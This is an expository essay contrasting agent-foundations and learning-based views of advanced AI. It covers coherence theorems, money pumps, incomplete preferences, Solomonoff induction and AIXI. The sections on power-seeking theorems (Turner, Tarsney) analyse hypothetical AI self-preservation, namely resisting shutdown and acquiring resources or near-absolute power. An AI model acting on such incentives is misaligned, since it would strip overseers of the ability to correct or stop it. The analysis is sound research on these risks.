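# Mathematical intelligence and learned intelligence: two pictures of what advanced AI is and how it will arise

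## The two pictures and the questions that separate them

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what kind of thing it will be. On the mathematical picture, an advanced AI is best understood as an approximation to an ideal reasoner, which has beliefs, a measure of how good each outcome is, and a rule for choosing actions. On the learned picture, it is best understood through its training data and training process, which give it many dispositions that appear only in some contexts. The mathematical picture took shape before there were any general-purpose AIs to study. The learned picture gained ground with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The picture a person starts from affects which dangers they expect, how suddenly they think powerful AI will arrive, and which safety research they think is worth doing.

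### Agents and networks

An agent, in the usual technical sense, is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives rationality as the usual criterion of intelligence for agents. This notion comes from statistics and economics, and roughly means the ability to make good decisions, plans and inferences.

The standard model of rational choice combines a probability for each outcome, given each action, with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to carrying an umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to getting soaked. If the chance of rain is 30%, going without the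 umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes the umbrella. If the chance is 10%, going without has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it at home. The forecast changes her beliefs and therefore her action, but not her utility function. Much of the dispute is about whether real systems separate beliefs from goals this cleanly.

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula whose constants, called weights, nobody picks by hand. The network turns its input, such as a passage of text, into numbers. Each of its many layers then multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights start out random, and gradient descent then adjusts them. A program runs the network on some examples,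 expresses its error as a single number L, and calculates for every weight *w* how L would change if *w* rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, *w* ← *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, then repeats the process with the next examples.

In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the network learns from stretches of text to predict the next piece. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large error. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers train the model on example conversations and use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour received a high score. The score may come from a person's rating or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

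Nobody in this process writes down a belief, a goal or a rule for choosing. If the finished model has any, training put them into the weights, and researchers have to look for them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, attributes the recent dramatic changes in AI research to this emphasis on learning over pre-programming. It also treats action as a way of learning in its own right, and gives playing strategic games, piloting vehicles and writing programs as examples.

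### The plan to design a mind

The mathematical picture began as an engineering plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and treated the differences between its psychology and ours as partly up to its designers. *The Plan to Singularity*, another early document, even includes plans for a purpose-built AI architecture and a new programming language, Flare.

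The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) later divided the work into two phases. Phase I covered theory and tools, and the design and engineering of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) became the central focus only in Phase II. The theorists were to formalise general intelligence with probability theory and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They also needed a formal notion of ethical behaviour so that they could prove theorems about an AI's ethics. They were to extend decision theory to software that rewrites its own source code, and to find the conditions under which its goals survive the rewriting. The programme also called for new programming languages that would let developers prove a program correct and still run it at a useful speed.

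Yudkowsky wanted proofs because an AI might modify itself. He illustrated his reasoning with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. By the same reasoning, an AI that could modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original goals, so an error in those goals would persist as its abilities grew. His contributor profile on Edge, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, gives a "reflective decision theory" as an example of what he was after, meaning a foundation for describing agents that rewrite their own code and keep stable preferences. He was still taking this approach when a grant-maker questioned him for Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it", and the strategy was to gather people who could map out all the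 theoretical problems on the way.

The planners also gave learning a role. Researchers in the same programme expected the first AGI to resemble an artificial baby more than an artificial adult, and they called for a developmental psychology to guide its teachers. The designers meant to understand the goal system and the learning rule, and to let the machine learn the facts.

This line of work became known as agent foundations. It uses mathematics to study idealised reasoning agents, to learn what any capable agent must be like. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* groups four problems under the heading of highly reliable agent designs. They are realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has neither proved nor refuted) and Vingean reflection (how an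 agent can reason about a successor cleverer than itself).

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, tried to explain his scepticism of agent foundations by comparing two scientific concepts. Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as indispensable to biology, but no biologist can write an equation for an organism's fitness in simpler terms, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo called the attitude that intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality". People with this attitude find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, that AGI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they cause no apparent harm. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, mainly because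 the examples we have (humans, animals and neural networks) are all messy.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that this misdescribed the position. He placed his own and his colleagues' views closer to the fitness end. But he argued that biologists had learned a great deal from a theory of evolution even though organisms are messy, and he wanted a similar theory of rational agency. He also disputed that researchers in the field study perfect reasoners for their own sake. He said they inherited the idea of a perfect reasoner from older decision theory and have been trying to fit it into the physical world, where computing power is finite. He granted that some of the resulting constructions still need enormous amounts of it.

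Another participant in the discussion doubted that a theory like that of evolutionary fitness would be very useful in practice. The participant argued that engineers can build one abstraction on top of another only if each layer's predictions are almost exact, and that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them rather than evolutionary fitness. Demski answered that confidence in a system's security comes instead from an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

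The exchange led Ngo to restate his point in a follow-up comment, which by 2020 he preferred to his original essay. He then saw the core disagreement as how much we can learn about the systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. We can say that one animal is fitter than another without believing in a perfectly fit animal, and perhaps "perfectly rational" is as meaningless as "perfectly fit". The disagreement about the limiting case separates the two pictures better than the question of whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness, because Demski could accept the comparison with fitness and continue his research unchanged.

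### What "inscrutable" meant

A later exchange on the forum LessWrong clarifies what the mathematical picture assumed about the inside of a machine. In 2022, Yudkowsky had written of inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers, apparently regarding them as a bad choice by AI developers. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked what the alternative could have been. An AGI has to know, for example, that tyres are usually black. If programmers write every such fact into the source code, the code grows so long that nobody can follow it. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that finds the facts. That algorithm may well be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 is still inscrutable.

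The replies offered several readings. One was that Yudkowsky had hoped for a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format, so that a person could examine any single concept even if there were a billion of them. Another reader applied a rule from software security, that the methods of construction should be restricted from the start because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is close to hopeless. A third recalled that under the original plan, the finished mind might well be opaque, but its makers would have a proof that its goals were good. One respondent disagreed with all of these and argued that the task itself makes opacity unavoidable. Images and sounds arrive as large sets of numbers, and judging them sensibly requires weighing thousands of numbers at once and producing probabilities, so the respondent expected any machine that does this to look like a giant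 matrix.

The most useful answer located the hoped-for clarity in how the agent forms beliefs and makes decisions. One module would turn sense data into beliefs by a known rule, another would generate actions, and a utility function that people could read would grade them. Another participant built on that answer and attributed three assumptions to agent foundations as it stood before language models:

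- An AI's decision process is separable from its world-model, so that one could connect it to a different world-model.
- The decision process is comprehensible to humans and takes far less space to describe than the world-model does.
- As systems grow more powerful, their decision processes approach an ideal decision theory that humans can also state briefly and understand.

These three assumptions are one reader's reconstruction, and they fit some sources better than others. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda treats world-models and decision theory as separate problems, which fits the assumption of separability. Demski describes a field trying to adapt the ideal of a perfect reasoner to the real world, which fits the assumption of convergence less well. The participant who listed the assumptions also said that language models violate all three, and that they mix knowledge and decision-making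 in one network, but cited no experiments.

### Four questions

The two pictures differ on four questions, and a person can side with the mathematical picture on some and the learned picture on others. Is there a compact theory of intelligence? Do capable systems keep their goals separate from their knowledge? Do they approach the ideal as they become more capable? Where does capability come from, and how fast does it grow?

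People who believe in a compact theory of intelligence often cite computation, because Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) takes this as its model. Altair cannot think of an experiment that would help him, because he believes he already has the information he needs about agents and lacks only an understanding of it. A critic replied at length that computation may be a rare exception, that most intuitive notions have never been formalized so neatly, and that only observation can show whether a piece of mathematics applies to anything. The earlier debate over Ngo's essay produced two sharper arguments. One commenter compared a particular mind to the coastline of Africa, which has no simple description, and the theory of intelligence to the planetary physics that determines which coastlines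 are possible. A doubter cited the multiplication of two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, while faster methods take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 but are more complicated. If thinking is similar, better minds will be harder to describe. These are all analogies, and I don't expect them to settle the question.

Whether a system's goals are separate from its knowledge is a question about its internal structure. The walker's goals are separate, since anyone could read her utility function or replace it without changing what she knows about the weather. One participant in the thread that Byrnes started hoped that researchers would find a similar structure inside trained networks and replace the values there, but he saw a difficulty. A goal has to refer to things such as humans or kindness, and the system's concepts of these come from training and may differ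 slightly from ours. Outward behaviour cannot show whether goals and knowledge are separate. In a reply to a critic, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky is willing to call something an agency if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way as seen from outside, whether it consists of one agent or a hundred. A system could meet that description without having any part that stores a goal. The theorems about rational preference don't settle the question either, because they concern a system's choices and do not specify the mechanism that produces them.

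On convergence, Ngo reported a conversation with a friend who held that contradictory preferences that a human can tolerate would break the thought processes of a much larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be an odd collection of modules, and that there may be no single correct way to scale a person up. Altair partly agrees with the friend, holding that powerful agents will display the phenomenon he studies, although existing models do not. His critic asks why a theory that does not describe humans or present models should hold for the first dangerous system, which may be nearly as messy as they are.

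The early planners expected capability to come from insight. Yudkowsky's circle borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario in which a small team finds some deep principles and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement would make the next one easier, a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good had named the intelligence explosion. If capability comes instead from data and ever larger training runs, its cost is visible and it may rise gradually. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, an exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, applies the two expectations to GPT-3. Yudkowsky had described the model as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must begin to understand them at a higher level of abstraction.

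Many people hold views between these two pictures. The forum post *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* still seeks a general theory, but not one centered on agents. It argues that cognition can be largely disconnected from volition, and favors foundations of "intelligent systems" instead. Others accept that learned matrices were the only route to capable AI, and are more frightened because nobody can read the goals out of them.

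People often combine the two pictures, believing that today's models are messy but that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, will not be. Almost any report of muddled reasoning in a current model is compatible with this view. Evidence against it would have to come from a trend in which models kept growing more capable but their choices came no closer to those of a single-minded reasoner.

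## Theorems about rational preference and power

The belief that very capable AI will reason like a single-minded agent, even if today's models do not, rests partly on mathematics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four rules acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Writers on AI risk added that an agent that breaks the rules will throw away things it cares about, so capable agents will come to obey them. More recent theorems are about whether an agent that already maximises utility will seek power. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but people disagree about whether their assumptions hold for an AI that somebody might train.

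### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in this theory, assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A 30% chance of getting soaked and a 70% chance of staying dry is one lottery, and staying dry for certain is another. Write L ≽ M if an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. If L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L. If both hold, it is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences:

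- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and some other gamble between L and N is worse than M. No outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it spoils every gamble.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble that yields L with probability *p* and N otherwise to a gamble that yields M with probability *p* and N otherwise. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.

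Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the result in its standard form. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when

Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sums run over all outcomes *o*, and L(*o*) is the probability of *o* under L. The agent therefore prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

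The numbers come from the agent's own choices. The walker with the umbrella likes staying dry with her hands free best and getting soaked least, so we can set the utilities of these outcomes at 10 and 0. We then offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble between the other two outcomes, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at an 80% chance of staying dry with her hands free, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying each utility by 4 and adding 10 turns 10, 8 and 0 into 50, 42 and 10, and her choices stay the same.

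The theorem gives no reason why an agent should obey the axioms. People usually look for that reason in money pumps.

### Money pumps and the coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to exchange any item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a dollar to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. The agent then has A again and is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can start another round.

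Yudkowsky's main statement of the argument, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, opens with circular preferences of this kind. He was answering people who wondered how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason with probabilities and utilities when nobody had seen one. His answer was that many separate results about avoiding self-defeating behaviour lead to expected utility, and he compared them to spotlights trained on a single structure. Written out in full, the argument from there to dangerous AI has four steps:

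1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to choose dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Dominated strategies waste resources. Competition and training weed out agents that pursue them, and an agent that notices its losses will reform its own preferences.
3. Sufficiently capable AIs will therefore be coherent, in the decision theorist's sense that their preferences fit a single utility function.
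4. A coherent AI will pursue goals in the outside world, so it will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the step from coherence to goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that the function may depend on the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores as much. The construction works for a robot that only twitches, and even for the victim of the money pump, whose utility function assigns 1 to handing over a dollar at each swap. So the claim that an AI will maximise some utility function does not, on its own, exclude any behaviour, and cannot imply that the AI will resist being switched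 off.

The trick fails if utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The pump's victim ends up with the same item and less money, which can't be an improvement under such a utility function if the victim values money. But von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what counts as an outcome, and an agent may care about how a state came about. For example, a chess player who wants to win without cheating prefers a winning position reached fairly to the same position reached by cheating. Shah himself thought that people would probably build AIs with goals, but he based this on facts about people and training, and denied that the theorem added any support.

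In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez agreed that Shah's reasoning was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. Another participant in the debate argued that the connection comes from physical limits on size. A table listing the right action for every possible history would be larger than the physical universe, so any AI that people can build must follow a more compact rule, and compact rules are more likely to look like the pursuit of a goal. Shah largely agreed, but pointed out that a random number generator wired to a motor is also compact, though it pursues no goal.

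### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first step, finding that none of the results people cite for it establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, isn't either. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, since they show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected-utility maximisation, but its proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

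The theorems depend most on completeness, which the economist Robert Aumann called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in 1962. The axiom is not trivial, because an agent that has to take one of two options may still be unable to rank them. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of 10 dollars will choose the first as soon as it contains 11. Someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't decide when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness forbids it.

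An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It may exchange them for the album, since it does not prefer them to the album. It may then exchange the album for the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to the egg. It has lost a dollar for nothing, but its preferences never required it to make these swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything it likes less than one of them. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album.

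Thornley proves that the rule never leaves an agent with nothing acceptable to choose if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids B, because the agent earlier refused something better, A, and forces it to take C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, it also likes C less than A. Everything on offer is then worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given A up. The result also matters for the other three axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four in a 2022 book, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

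The dispute that followed was partly about words. A commenter pointed out that all theorems have assumptions, and gave a small theorem as an example. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever earns a trader money. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1, since otherwise a trader would profit from the round trip. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cyclic preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move assumes completeness. By the end the two agreed about the mathematics, and that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AIs will have goals.

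A more substantial reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close them. Such an agent is like a committee of two, in which one member prefers the egg, the other prefers the album, and either can veto a swap. The committee holds the egg. Someone offers the album for it, and will later offer the egg and a dollar for the album. The member who prefers the egg vetoes the first swap, so the committee never gets the dollar. The members would do better to strike a bargain beforehand, and enough such bargains would produce a complete ranking. Thornley answered that the committee misses out on the dollar only because it considers one swap at a time. If it looked ahead, it could accept both swaps without ranking the egg against the album.

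The agent with a memory is a counterexample to the claim that an agent without a utility function must be exploitable. It doesn't show that such agents are likely, which would require knowing what behavior training rewards.

### Pressure without proof

Defenders of the coherence argument have mostly retreated to a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered Shah by bringing in the agent's own preferences. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits the behaviour of an agent caught in a money pump, but an agent that wants to keep its money has a reason to stop trading. Its behaviour can therefore conflict with its preferences even when some utility function fits the behaviour. Grace concluded that agents come under pressure to be coherent, because those that notice the conflict reform themselves and those that don't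 notice it lose out to others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published the following month, also concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent but that there is some pressure towards coherence.

Knowing that an agent would reform its own preferences is not enough to predict what it would want afterwards. The agent with circular preferences can escape the pump by reversing any one of them. If it comes to prefer A to C, its ranking is A, B, C. If it comes to prefer B to A, the ranking is B, C, A, and if it comes to prefer C to B, the ranking is C, A, B. The trader can't exploit any of these rankings, but each has a different first choice.

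Selection is the more promising route, because training is a form of selection. Levine suggests that competition may favour agents that behave as if they had an objective, even if nobody designed them to. In a reply to Shah, one defender of the original argument went further, claiming that reinforcement learning based on later outcomes penalises any strategy that goes in circles and would strongly suppress an overriding preference for particular histories. A respondent agreed but noted that this adds a premise, that developers train their systems to have preferences about outcomes. That may well be true, since developers increasingly train for results. But the argument then depends on how they train, because the theorems only describe what follows once a system has such preferences.

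Selection also removes only the losses that occur. An agent trained to repair software wastes time if it keeps undoing and redoing the same change, so training will discourage that cycle. If no task offers it a chain of swaps among A, B and C, circular preferences among the three cause it no loss. This suggests that training produces coherence unevenly, with the most where developers set tasks and score results. Coherence may spread as tasks become longer and more varied, and researchers have begun to measure whether it does.

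### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose an AI does maximise expected utility over outcomes, but nobody knows what it values. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that it would want to survive and acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner and co-authors formalised this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves forever through a finite set of states. Each state *s* has a reward R(*s*), and the agent maximises the sum of γ^*t* × R(*s* at step *t*), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

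Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with three doors, each leading to a room where it can stay forever. Being off is worth 0.6 per step, the best room is worth 0.7 per step, and the corridor is worth nothing. With discount factor γ, going left has a total value of 0.6/(1 − γ). Going right has a total value of 0.7γ/(1 − γ), because the room's rewards start a step later. At γ = 0.8 the agent goes left, since 3 is more than 2.8. At γ = 0.99 it goes right, since 69.3 is more than 60. A patient enough agent chooses the path to the best final state.

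If the rewards are shuffled among the four final states and no two are equal, each state comes out best in a quarter of the arrangements. A patient agent goes left only if being off is best, so it avoids being switched off in three-quarters of the arrangements. With 99 doors, it would avoid being switched off in 99% of them. The theorems generalise this counting argument. For most reward functions, with "most" defined by shuffling, the optimal behaviour leads towards parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states. There are always exceptions, such as a reward function that gives the highest reward to being off.

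### Power as a range of possibilities

Theorems of this kind depend on the particular form of the agent's rewards and environment, and some philosophers have doubted that they support much concern about catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result. He models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities will not change. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats its utility function as random. Exchanging the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

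Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If position X allows every lottery that position Y allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose X, because X is never worse and is better for some utility functions. If X extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because at X it can take whatever lottery it would have picked at Y and shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

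The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will risk to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 from its current position and 0.9 from a more powerful one, and a failed attempt to gain power would leave it with 0. If the attempt fails with probability *p*, it is worthwhile when 0.9 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.5, so the agent will accept any chance of failure below about 44%. Survival also counts as power on this definition, because a destroyed agent has only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing, which a surviving agent can usually also obtain by doing nothing.

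Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they rarely compare so neatly. Comparing the sizes of the two ranges instead can mislead. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up yields outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

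Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will favour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 5/6 from the other position. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the probability of its favourite. Which position gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which is assumed to be unknown.

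The difficulty disappears near the top of the scale. Whatever its utility function, an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could anywhere else, and almost complete control is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems are more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world like the present, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things worth having. He also notes that an agent can have power in his sense without anyone else losing out. If every member of a group of friends will accept any pizza topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

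### From ideal agents to trained networks

Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation because it is the standard account of instrumental rationality, but he is sceptical that training will enforce it by eliminating exploitable agents. All the power theorems describe what an agent would do if it had a utility function over outcomes and always acted on it, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to produce such an agent. A network trained to predict text learns which continuations are likely, and there is no obvious reason why these should also best serve a fixed ranking of outcomes.

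The assumption of random goals also needs care. It is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but developers train models on human writing and ratings, which don't treat all outcomes alike. Turner has granted that the rewards developers choose may not resemble the distributions in his theorems, though he doubted that this mattered much, since the work still reveals the pressures that optimisation creates. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. He writes that, for all he has shown, they may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

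Another gap between the ideal agent and real systems is computation. The ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly and compares every available plan. With 10 options at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 sequences of actions, so any real system has to take shortcuts. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. Two systems could approximate the same ideal with different shortcuts and fail in different situations.

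Reinforcement learning does not close these gaps, even though developers write down a numerical reward, because many different dispositions could have earned the same score on the training tasks. Levine notes that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward function as its own utility function, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it. He thinks a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

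## Theorems about ideal prediction, and what trained networks approximate

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described how an ideal reasoner would form its beliefs, which the theorems about rational preference do not explain. His theory is the closest the mathematical picture comes to a compact account of intelligence. It concerns predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is also the task on which developers pretrain language models.

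### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor takes a string of 0s and 1s and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. It starts with every program that a universal computer could run and keeps those whose output begins with the string so far. It gives a program ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

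Suppose the string so far is 010101, and only two programs reproduce it. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 10 bits long and prints 010101, then 1s forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1024, so the predictor gives the shorter program 32/33 of the total weight and assigns a probability of about 97% to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the predictor discards the shorter program and gives the longer one all the weight.

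If the shortest program that generates the data is N bits long, the predictor makes at most N errors, however long the sequence. Each time it predicts the likelier symbol and is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−N, the weight of that program, so this can happen at most N times.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins this predictor to the maximisation of reward. A policy is a rule that selects an action after each history. Let V(π, *e*) be the expected total of discounted rewards that policy π earns in environment *e*, and K(*e*) the length of the shortest program that simulates *e*. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

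Σ 2^−K(*e*) × V(π, *e*),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. Its beliefs, its reward and its rule for choosing are separate, as the mathematical picture expects.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some run forever without printing another symbol. Turing proved that no general method can identify these in advance. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of the total weight would rise towards the true value, but there would be no way to tell how close it was. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI can't be approximated even in this endless way, although an agent that accepts any policy within a small margin of the best can be. Sterkenburg concluded in 2018, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports, that no computable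 approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor, even though people often treat the ideal as something that practical systems can approach.

### Logical induction

A real reasoner also has limited time to think. Someone who has not worked out the trillionth digit of π would sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance, but standard probability theory does not allow this. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reasoner with coherent beliefs, meaning beliefs that respect logic and the laws of probability, assigns probability 1 to every provable statement. That includes the output of any computation that finishes, so such a reasoner would already be certain of the digit.

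*Logical Induction* (2016), also from Yudkowsky's institute, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. It treats each statement as a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the probability as the share's price. Roughly, the prices must not allow any trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses to make unlimited profits. If the algorithm kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for digit after digit, a trader could profit by selling the shares, so the price has to settle near 10 cents for digits that take too long to compute.

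This algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. But the requirement concerns profits over unlimited time, so it does not limit how wrong the prices can be on any particular day.

### How complex a predictor must be

Solomonoff's definition of an ideal predictor fits on one line. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no computable predictor can be almost as short and almost as general. He counts a predictor as able to learn a sequence if, after some point, it predicts every symbol correctly, and he allows it unlimited data, memory and time.

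For any such predictor, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by repeatedly asking it to predict the next symbol and writing down the opposite. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If a predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of up to *n* bits, then the sequence it always gets wrong must need a program longer than *n* bits, so the predictor itself must be at least about *n* bits long.

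Legg also shows that, for large *n*, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That predictor would then have a description much shorter than *n* bits, which would contradict the first theorem. Legg puts the threshold for *n* at around 1,000 bits, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

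Some critics of agent foundations read too much into this theorem when they cite it to explain why the search for a computable theory of learning disappointed. Legg also proves that the troublesome sequences are practically impossible to compute. If some program prints the *n*th symbol of a sequence within 2^*n* steps for all large enough *n*, then one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and copies the first one that fits the symbols so far. After 100 symbols this would take more than 10^60 steps, so nobody could use it. Speed is therefore the obstacle for any sequence that a person is likely to meet.

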